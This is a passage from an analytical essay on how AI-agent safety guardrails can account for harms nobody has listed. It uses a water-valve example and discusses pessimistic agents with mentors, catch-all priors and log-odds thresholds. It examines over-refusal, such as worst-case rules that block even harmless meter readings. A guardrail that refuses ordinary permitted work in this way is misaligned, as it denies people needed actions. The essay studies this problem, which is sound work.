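A reviewer may be good at noticing worn seals but bad at noticing anything the engineers left off their list. Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing harm from listed mechanisms and a 10% chance for unlisted ones. If $h$ is 0.2, asking the reviewer costs about €1,700 on average, acting costs €3,200 and refusing costs €5,000, so the guardrail should ask. If $h$ is 1, asking costs about €5,300, and refusing is slightly cheaper. The range rule in the first table would send both cases to a person, although in the second most of the danger comes from something that person probably won't notice.

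The reviewer's method therefore matters a great deal. A reviewer who only reads the estimator's output has much the same list of hypotheses as the estimator, but one who walks down the street in July might see something missing from that list, such as a hose hanging in a tank.

### A threshold below the reserve

A more basic problem with the worst-case rule is that it refuses every action if the threshold is below the reserve, whatever the engineers know about the action. With $h = 1$, the estimate is $a + r(1-a)$, which is never less than $r$.

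Suppose the reserve is 5%, the threshold is 1%, and an AI agent proposes to read a water meter. Under every listed theory, reading a meter can't contaminate anything, so $a$ is zero. The estimate is still 5%, and the guardrail refuses. Further evidence about meters can't lower the estimate, because $a$ is already zero. The range rule does only a little better. The top of its range is also at least 5%, so it would send every meter reading to a person.

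Cost-based thresholds make this likely for the most serious harms. If contamination would cost €10 million, the guardrail could allow an action only if the reserve were below 0.05%, and supporting so small a reserve would take very good evidence. With a log of 1,000 incidents, for example, the estimated chance of a new kind of incident is uncertain by a percentage point or more.

Setting $h$ to 1 for every action implies that reading a meter is certain to contaminate the water if all three theories of the pipes are false, which isn't really cautious reasoning about meters.

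### The catch-all as a veto

The pessimistic harm bound described earlier is the highest harm probability given by any theory in the plausible set, and a smaller $\alpha$ lets more theories into that set. A developer might try to protect this bound against missing theories by adding the catch-all to the set and assigning it a harm probability of 1.

With a 5% reserve, the posteriors are 66.5% for sound pipes, 19% for worn seals, 9.5% for a cracked main and 5% for the catch-all. The catch-all ranks last, so it stays in the set if $\alpha$ is 0.05 or less. The bound is then 100% for every action, including reading a meter. If $\alpha$ is higher, the catch-all drops out and the bound is the same as without a reserve. Averaging at least gave an intermediate value, 7.16%.

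So the catch-all blocks every action until its posterior falls below roughly $\alpha$. Whether it ever does depends on the stand-in likelihood. Suppose the only listed theory is that the pipes are sound, the reserve starts at 5%, and $\alpha$ is 0.0004, as in the winter closures example.

| Stand-in likelihood for the catch-all | Clean closures before the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Each closure has an even chance of being clean | 8 |
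| Closures are clean at some fixed but unknown rate, with every rate equally probable | 131 |
| Every closure is certain to be clean | Never |

The hose is equally dangerous in all three rows. When the veto ends, the bound for a summer closure drops in one step from 100% to zero.

Adding the catch-all also doesn't restore the guarantee that failed when the true theory was missing. If a theory with a prior of 5% is true, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.25%. This guarantee holds only for a theory that gives the data their true probabilities, which the first stand-in doesn't do. With that stand-in, the catch-all's posterior falls below 0.25% after five clean closures, even if none of the listed theories is right.

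### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, found a way to plan for the worst case without rejecting every action. Their idealized agent learns from rewards and considers a countable set of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and selects them in order until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

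An agent like this would avoid trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor's behaviour would earn in that world. If this exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the worst-case value of every plan is zero.

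The main safety result is about events that have never happened. For any such event $E$, consider a world-model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. We can call this the doom theory for $E$. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the doom theory fits the data as well as the true theory does, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doom theory very probably stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately bring about $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor. Writing $w_E$ for the prior of the doom theory, Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11 becomes

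$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

This could work well in the hose example. If nobody has ever closed the valve in summer, "a summer closure" is an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first one to the mentor. Nobody has to think of a hose or even specify that contaminated water is bad, so the result covers unlisted harms as well as unlisted mechanisms. Because a doom theory makes ordinary predictions about everything except its own event, the agent can keep closing the valve in winter, whereas the catch-all with $h = 1$ ruled out winter closures and meter readings along with everything else.

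The protection depends heavily on the mentor. A town employee who doesn't know about the hose could make the first summer closure and contaminate a house. If that closure happened to be harmless, it would refute the doom theory and give the agent a precedent to follow. Cohen and Hutter say that the catastrophe must be one the mentor can be trusted not to cause. The agent must also be able to recognise the event. If nothing in its history reveals the season, it can't tell a summer closure from any other.

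The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true world-model has a prior of 1% and the doom theory takes 20 more bits to describe than the true model. For a 95% guarantee, the agent can ignore only models that together hold at most about one part in two billion of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the true model's weight. Even if that weight were close to 1, the agent could ignore only about one part in 20 million.

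They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor, because people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. They may be right, but at 99% pessimism the theorem covers an event only if its doom theory has a prior above 1%. An agent pessimistic enough for the guarantee to apply might have far fewer chances to outperform its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

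These results don't bound how long any of this takes, so a town couldn't tell from them whether the mentor has to be on duty for a month or a century. Cohen and Hutter explain that the usual finite guarantees are impossible in general environments, because an early mistake may be irreversible. They also assume that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one, that its set of mentor-models includes the real mentor, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. They have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

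### Assigning a value to the unknown

Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious about new events, but it doesn't assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of". Economists have modeled decision makers who do. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that preserves the ratios between old probabilities, originally described people who believed at every stage that they had thought of everything. Karni and Vierø dropped that assumption in *Awareness of Unawareness*, a 2014 working paper published in 2017.

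They add a consequence called "none of the above" to the list. With two acts and two known consequences, this increases the number of states of the world from four to nine, and in five of the nine at least one act leads to something unknown. The decision maker assigns a probability to each state and a utility to the unknown consequence, which is high if the unknown excites her and low if she fears it.

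In their example, a traveller in Spain wants to reach India. On the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope, she expects either to arrive safely or to sink. If she sails west, where nobody has gone before, she thinks something else might happen. Only the western route has this unknown outcome, so she takes the familiar one if she would rather arrive safely than face the unknown and doesn't think that sailing west is much less likely to sink her.

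This is the fixed-value rule with a reserve that can differ between acts, as the guardrail needed for the water meter. But Karni and Vierø derive the probability and utility of the unknown from the decision maker's preferences. Their axioms show that a person who chooses consistently acts as if she had these two numbers, though they don't show which values an engineer ought to choose.

Under one of the axioms, the unknown also has the same utility whichever act leads to it. Karni and Vierø need some restriction because they only allow bets that someone could settle, and a promise to deliver "whatever new thing we discover" can't be settled in a state where nobody discovers anything. A single utility seems unrealistic for the water company, since an unknown consequence of closing a main valve is probably worse than an unknown consequence of reading a meter.

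Karni and Vierø describe two related models that correspond to other rules in the first table. In a 2014 model by Alon, the decision maker acts as if there were one extra state, in which every act has its worst available consequence. For the valve this would be contaminated water, which is the same as setting $h$ to 1. For the meter it might be a wasted hour, so the guardrail could allow the reading. But the worst available consequence must already be on the list, so this model does not protect against unlisted harms. In a 2010 model by Kochov, a decision maker who knows that her view may be incomplete has a set of priors, which leads to something like the range rule.

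The 2014 paper also covers what happens to the reserve after a discovery, which earlier rules left open. When explorers mapped a new region, fewer regions remained, so the sense of ignorance shrank. After the discovery of the structure of DNA, the sense of ignorance may have grown because the discovery raised so many questions. Karni and Vierø allow the reserve to shrink, grow or stay the same. Keeping it constant means moving probability back into it from the listed possibilities, as the engineers could have done after finding the hose. Someone whose reserve never shrinks must believe that there will always be more to discover.

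Karni and Vierø point out that the same model applies to consequences a person knows about but forgets to consider. This is probably common in AI systems. A language model may have been trained on many texts about siphons and still leave them out when it lists the risks of closing a valve.

### A separate chance of surprise for each action

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends this approach to decisions with long time horizons. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) considers a decision maker who repeatedly acts, observes the result and revises her beliefs about what causes what. In the basic model, she never suspects that her current beliefs are incomplete, even if surprises have forced her to abandon earlier ones.

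Two of their examples show how such a person can go wrong. In the first, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, not realising that people will breed them for the money. Some of the snakes escape and the cobra population grows, so he learns that he was mistaken. In the second, a tribe prays every morning because it believes that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, so the tribe never learns that it is mistaken.

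If a guardrail wrongly allows a summer closure, people will discover the mistake from the contaminated water, but only after the harm. A guardrail that wrongly refuses every summer closure will never be corrected this way, because no closure will take place to show that the refusals were wrong.

Halpern and colleagues then add a decision maker who knows that she may be missing something. She values an action $A$ at

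$$V(A) = \xi(A)\,v^* + \big(1-\xi(A)\big)\,E(A)$$

Here $\xi(A)$ is the probability that the action will produce a surprise she can't currently explain, $v^*$ is her best guess at the value of such a surprise, and $E(A)$ is the expected value of the action if no surprise occurs. The formula has the same form as the harm estimate, with a separate reserve for each action. If the engineers put the chance of a surprise at 5% for closing the valve and 0.01% for reading a meter, a guardrail with $h = 1$ and a threshold of 1% would still refuse the closure but allow the reading.

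The value $v^*$ of a surprise may be higher than that of the decision maker's known options, because a surprise can teach her something useful. Halpern and colleagues note that novelty becomes attractive when the known options are poor. An AI agent that reasoned this way might try an untested valve because every tested one had performed poorly. A guardrail should use only the expected harm of a surprise, so that a higher chance of surprise always counts against an action whose known risk is low.

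The model doesn't specify $\xi$ or how to update it after each observation. The incident log could provide a first estimate. After 50,000 actions, 25 causes in the log had occurred only once. Suppose 24 of those incidents followed the 5,000 valve closures and one followed the 45,000 other actions. The estimated chance that an action leads to an incident with a new cause is then 0.48% for a closure and 0.002% for any other action. These are already probabilities of harm, so they replace the whole product $r \times h$. Adding 0.48% to the listed theories' 2.27% gives the closure a total of about 2.75%, below the 5% threshold.

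The figure for other actions depends on a single incident, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The figure for closures is a year-round average, so it is a poor guide to July if most closures took place in winter. Refusing an action can also have surprising consequences, so refusal needs its own $\xi$.

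## Whether unknown harm favours refusing over acting

Leaving the valve open can go wrong in ways nobody has listed, just as closing it can. A hidden leak upstream might be letting sewage into the main, for example, and an open valve would carry it to the houses. So the probability of harm from unlisted mechanisms needs two values, $h_A$ for acting and $h_R$ for refusing. If $a$ and $b$ are the corresponding harm probabilities under the listed theories, the difference between the two options is

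$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{refuse}) = (1-r)(a-b) + r\,(h_A - h_R)$$

The reserve $r$ is the same for both options, because whether the list is missing something doesn't depend on what the engineers decide.

If $h_A$ and $h_R$ are equal, the last term is zero, and the reserve shrinks the difference without changing which option looks safer. Suppose the listed theories give a 2.27% chance of contamination if the valve closes and 0.2% if it stays open. The gap is 2.07 percentage points with no reserve and 1.97 with a reserve of 5%. With the same 5% reserve, $h_A$ and $h_R$ would have to differ by more than 19 percentage points to reverse a gap of one point.

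Some unlisted possibilities affect every option equally. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), give the example of someone choosing a pension, who can ignore the possibility of a meteorite that would kill everyone because it would ruin every pension. But the engineers need a reason to assume that unlisted mechanisms in the water supply would also affect every option equally.

### Mirror-image stories

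In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people are clueless about whether their actions do more good than harm overall, because most of the consequences are unpredictable and lie far in the future. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes one of Lenman's examples, in which a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

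Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that an action's unpredictable effects usually don't cancel out. If an action had 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would typically be about 80 units from zero, which could easily outweigh the effect the person intended.

Greaves thinks we can still compare *expected* values. For any story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can ignore them, because they add nothing to the expected difference between the two actions.

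Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle gives contradictory answers when people divide the possibilities differently. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one half (red or not red) or much less (red, blue, green and so on). Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails, but thinks it is clearly right for stories that are exact counterparts.

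Shiller replies instead that if many events are genuinely a matter of chance, most actions may make little difference to how likely the various futures are. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't affect which card someone draws after a fair shuffle.

A guardrail that estimates a narrowly defined harm, such as water contamination, avoids much of this problem because it can leave out unrelated effects, such as the rise of a dictator in the 22nd century. For some of the relevant effects, there is also an equally plausible story that favours the opposite choice. Closing the valve might delay a van whose driver would otherwise have crashed into a pumping station, but leaving the valve open might equally well delay that van.

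The hose has no such counterpart, because only a fall in pressure can draw liquid back through it. The leaking sewer has none either, since only an open valve lets the sewage through. Even before they think of either mechanism, the engineers may know that low pressure tends to let things into pipes and that open valves tend to spread whatever is already there. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. There are reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of each option to be worse, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other.

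Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so being unable to settle the question doesn't justify assigning each side a probability of one half. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, the engineers have even less reason to assume that $h_A$ and $h_R$ are equal.

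Greaves considers using a set of probability functions for complex cases. Suppose leaving the valve open would delay a repair, so the listed theories give leaving it open a 3% chance of harm and closing it a 2.27% chance. With a 5% reserve, and with $h_A$ and $h_R$ each anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, closing the valve could be from 2.7 percentage points safer to 1.3 percentage points more dangerous than leaving it open.

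A liberal rule permits an option unless another option is better according to every function in the set, so it would permit both closing the valve and leaving it open. A restrictive rule forbids an option if another is better according to any function in the set, so it would permit neither. Greaves also describes a version on which it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. The valve has to be either open or closed, so the restrictive rule can't guide the choice, and under the liberal rule the choice would have to depend on something other than the harm estimate.

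### A reserve in the log-odds rule

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in July 2026 already compares acting with refusing. It withholds an output if releasing it, with all other queries treated as before, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least $\alpha$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{release})}{1-P(\text{harm} \mid \text{release})} - \log\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{withhold})}{1-P(\text{harm} \mid \text{withhold})} \ge \alpha$$

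This $\alpha$ is separate from the one used to select the plausible theories for the pessimistic bound. The definitions include no separate reserve, so the calculations below illustrate what adding one would do and are not results from the paper.

Closing the valve has a 2.27% chance of causing harm, and leaving it open has a 0.2% chance. The excess is 2.45 in natural log odds, so closing the valve multiplies the odds of harm by about 11.6. The table adds a 5% reserve and uses a threshold of 1.

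| $h_A$ (closing) | $h_R$ (leaving open) | Harm if closed | Harm if left open | Excess log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | No reserve | 2.27% | 0.20% | 2.45 | Block |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.21% | 0.24% | 2.24 | Block |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.66% | 2.69% | 0.57 | Allow |
| 1 | 1 | 7.16% | 5.19% | 0.34 | Allow |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.16% | 2.69% | 1.03 | Block |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.66% | 0.24% | 3.01 | Block |

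A reserve with $h$ at 0.5 on both sides cuts the excess from 2.45 to 0.57, so the guardrail allows a closure it would otherwise have blocked. Assuming the worst on both sides makes the rule even more permissive. This happens because log-odds depend on the ratio of the two probabilities when both are small, and adding the same amount to each brings that ratio closer to one, even though the difference between them barely changes.

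This happens even when acting is twice as dangerous as refusing. In the fifth row, an unlisted mechanism is certain to contaminate the water if the valve closes, yet the excess is less than half of what it was without a reserve. For small probabilities, the reserve makes this rule stricter only if $h_A/h_R$ is greater than $a/b$, so here $h_A$ must be more than about eleven times $h_R$. A developer who added a reserve to be cautious could easily make the rule less strict.

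The weaker rule can be better. If reading a meter raised the chance of contamination from one in 10 million to one in a million, the excess would be 2.3, and a guardrail without a reserve would block it despite the tiny risk. An equal reserve on both sides would prevent this. To avoid infinite values, Bengio and colleagues limit how close to zero or one a probability can get before they take its log-odds. A lower limit of one in 10,000 would raise both meter probabilities to the same value, so the excess would be zero. A developer who wanted the reserve to add caution could leave it out of the comparison and use it in a separate limit on the total probability of harm.

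Bengio and colleagues also say that their comparison assumes withholding is the conservative option. When withholding carries its own risks, they say, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an AI agent needs a conservative default action. Leaving the valve open, for example, is a poor default when a burst water main is flooding a street.

### Reasons to expect more unknown harm from acting

Steele and Stefánsson show how a catch-all can count against acting. In their example, a policy-maker is considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She would prefer to go ahead in every event she can list, but she also includes a catch-all, with separate outcomes for going ahead and for refraining. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 10% and expects to gain 10 units of value from going ahead if one of the listed events occurs. She should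 refrain if she expects the catch-all outcome of going ahead to be more than 90 units worse than that of refraining.

They suggest that she might expect this because the unforeseen results of major technological changes have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. Their model makes her caution consistent, but it doesn't show that everyone should share it. Past technologies are a poor guide to valves, so the engineers would need reasons that apply to the closure.

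Irreversibility is probably the most familiar reason. The engineers can leave the valve open today and close it next week, but they can't recall contaminated water that someone has drunk. This makes waiting more valuable, but it doesn't make contamination more probable, so it isn't strictly a reason for a higher $h_A$. Suppose there is a 1% chance that closing the valve would cause contamination by an unlisted mechanism, at a cost of €1 million, and that postponing the closure costs €5,000. If an inspection during the delay would find and remove 80% of such mechanisms, waiting avoids an expected loss of €8,000 and is worthwhile. If it would find only 30%, the avoided loss is €3,000, which is less than the cost of postponing. But sometimes refusing is the irreversible choice. If water from a burst main is washing away the ground under a house, the engineers can reopen a closed valve an hour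 later, but they can't undo the collapse of the house.

The same calculation shows that acting loses a chance to learn only if someone would have used the delay to investigate. A week in which nobody looks for hoses leaves the probability of harm unchanged. A guardrail that refuses can also lose a chance to learn. Suppose the company has told every household to drink bottled water today because of other work. Closing the valve with dye in the nursery's tank would then be an unusually safe way to look for backflow.

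An action with a wide reach also has more ways to go wrong. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) cites the lesson from ecology that rapid changes to a complex, interconnected environment can be catastrophic even when each change looks minor. This is a good reason to assign a higher $h_A$ to an AI agent's plan to change the water pressure across a whole town than to a plan to close a valve on one street. However, if an unidentified chemical has entered that street's supply, closing the valve confines its unknown effects to a few houses, while refusing to close it exposes the rest of the town.

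The fourth reason is that an action may be unlike anything people have done before. *Clues for consequentialists* replies to Lenman that some patterns of action are known to have better consequences on average, even if nobody can trace the effects of a particular act. A first summer closure doesn't yet belong to a pattern with a good record. But a historical case described by Steele and Stefánsson shows the limits of this reason. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, coal was the usual source of energy in Europe, and some people saw importing it as a viable alternative. Few people then understood that burning coal would change the climate, so the important unknown harm came with the familiar option. Refusing can also be the unfamiliar option. If a company has flushed its mains every night for thirty years, a guardrail that blocks tonight's flush leaves water standing in them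 overnight for the first time in those thirty years.

Records can also make acting look worse than it is. The incident log lists harms that followed the company's actions, but it may omit a household that fell ill because nobody flushed a pipe. The engineers would then overestimate $h_A$ relative to $h_R$, unless they also searched for harms that followed refusals.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that your present probability for a claim should equal the probability you expect to have once you are aware of more possibilities, provided nothing else interferes with your judgement. If the engineers put $h_A$ at 0.2 but expect that a thorough review of closures would, on average, raise it to 0.3, they should use 0.3 now. Someone who violates this principle will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The principle rules out assuming equal values for convenience while expecting to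 abandon them later, but it doesn't predict what a review would find.

These counterexamples suggest that the engineers should base $h_A$ and $h_R$ on what each option would do to the water supply. Acting often deserves the higher value, especially if the action is new and far-reaching, but they shouldn't give an option the higher value merely because it is called an action.

### Small probabilities of enormous losses

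Even a tiny reserve can decide an expected-cost calculation if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose closing the valve has a one in a billion chance of causing an unlisted catastrophe that would cost €10 trillion. This adds €10,000 to the expected cost of closing it, twice the €5,000 cost of postponement. A guardrail that counted this risk only against acting would refuse to close the valve, and it would refuse almost any other action for the same reason.

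If refusing is exactly as likely as acting to cause the catastrophe, the two expected costs cancel. But a difference in probability of one in two billion would change the expected cost by €5,000, enough to decide between them, and nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely. If losses have no upper limit, the expected costs may be impossible to compare. Suppose each possible catastrophe is ten times as costly as the one before and half as likely. Each adds five times as much to the expected cost as the one before, so the total is infinite for both acting and refusing.

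One response is to cap the loss. With a cap of €100 million, the one-in-a-billion chance adds only 10 cents. The cap doesn't help if the engineers assume that every unlisted mechanism causes the greatest possible loss, because a 1% chance of losing €100 million still adds €1 million. It can also lead to reckless choices. Given a choice between a certain loss of €100 million and a 50% chance of losing €10 billion, engineers using the cap would count the gamble as an expected loss of only €50 million and prefer it.

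A cap is easier to defend when it comes from a physical limit, such as the number of houses beyond the valve. Without such a limit, the engineers could instead assume that the probability of a catastrophe falls faster than its harm grows. If each tenfold increase in harm made a catastrophe a hundred times less likely, all the larger ones together would add only 11% to the expected harm from the smallest. Past incidents might support this pattern for moderate harms, but they provide much less evidence about harms larger than any on record.

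The log-odds rule avoids infinite losses because it counts only whether the specified harm occurs. But like any single probability threshold, it treats one sick family and a poisoned town as equally bad.

### One unknown behind a thousand decisions

So far each closure has been a separate decision, but an AI agent might close valves a thousand times. Suppose the reserve is 1%, and an unlisted mechanism would give each closure a 1% chance of causing contamination. The probability of unlisted harm is then one in 10,000 per closure. The risk of the whole series depends on whether the same unlisted mechanism would affect every closure.

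| | One unknown shared by all 1,000 closures | A separate, independent unknown for each closure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of contaminations | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.97% | Less than 1 in 10 million |

If the unknown is shared, there is a 99% chance that it doesn't exist and no closure is affected. If it does exist, the engineers should expect about ten contaminations. If the unknowns are independent, at least one harm is much more likely, but a large cluster is almost impossible. A guardrail that checks one closure at a time calculates the same probability in both cases.

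Closures by one agent in one town probably share many unknowns. They may depend on the same wrong assumption about backflow, and if the same estimator approves closures in other towns, its estimates will omit the same possibilities there. A developer who assumed the closures were independent would therefore badly underestimate the chance of a large disaster, even if they had the right risk for each closure.

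Small increases in risk can also add up. A thousand releases that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.005 could together raise them by 5, increasing the chance of harm from 0.2% to 23%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of harm compared with a policy of always abstaining. To estimate that total correctly, the predictor has to represent the unknowns that different decisions share.

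Spreading the closures out over time reduces the damage from a shared unknown. Suppose the agent closes valves in batches of 50, and the engineers wait after each batch until any contamination would have been detected. If the shared mechanism exists and they stop after the first batch with a problem, they should expect about 1.3 contaminations instead of ten. This doesn't work if the harm takes years to appear, or if a hose is dangerous only in summer and all the early batches are in winter.

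Refusals can also share an unknown harm. If the guardrail blocks all 1,000 closures and the company needed them to flush its pipes, water could stagnate in every district at once. The engineers could guard against this by flushing a few districts under close supervision and comparing their water with that of the other districts.
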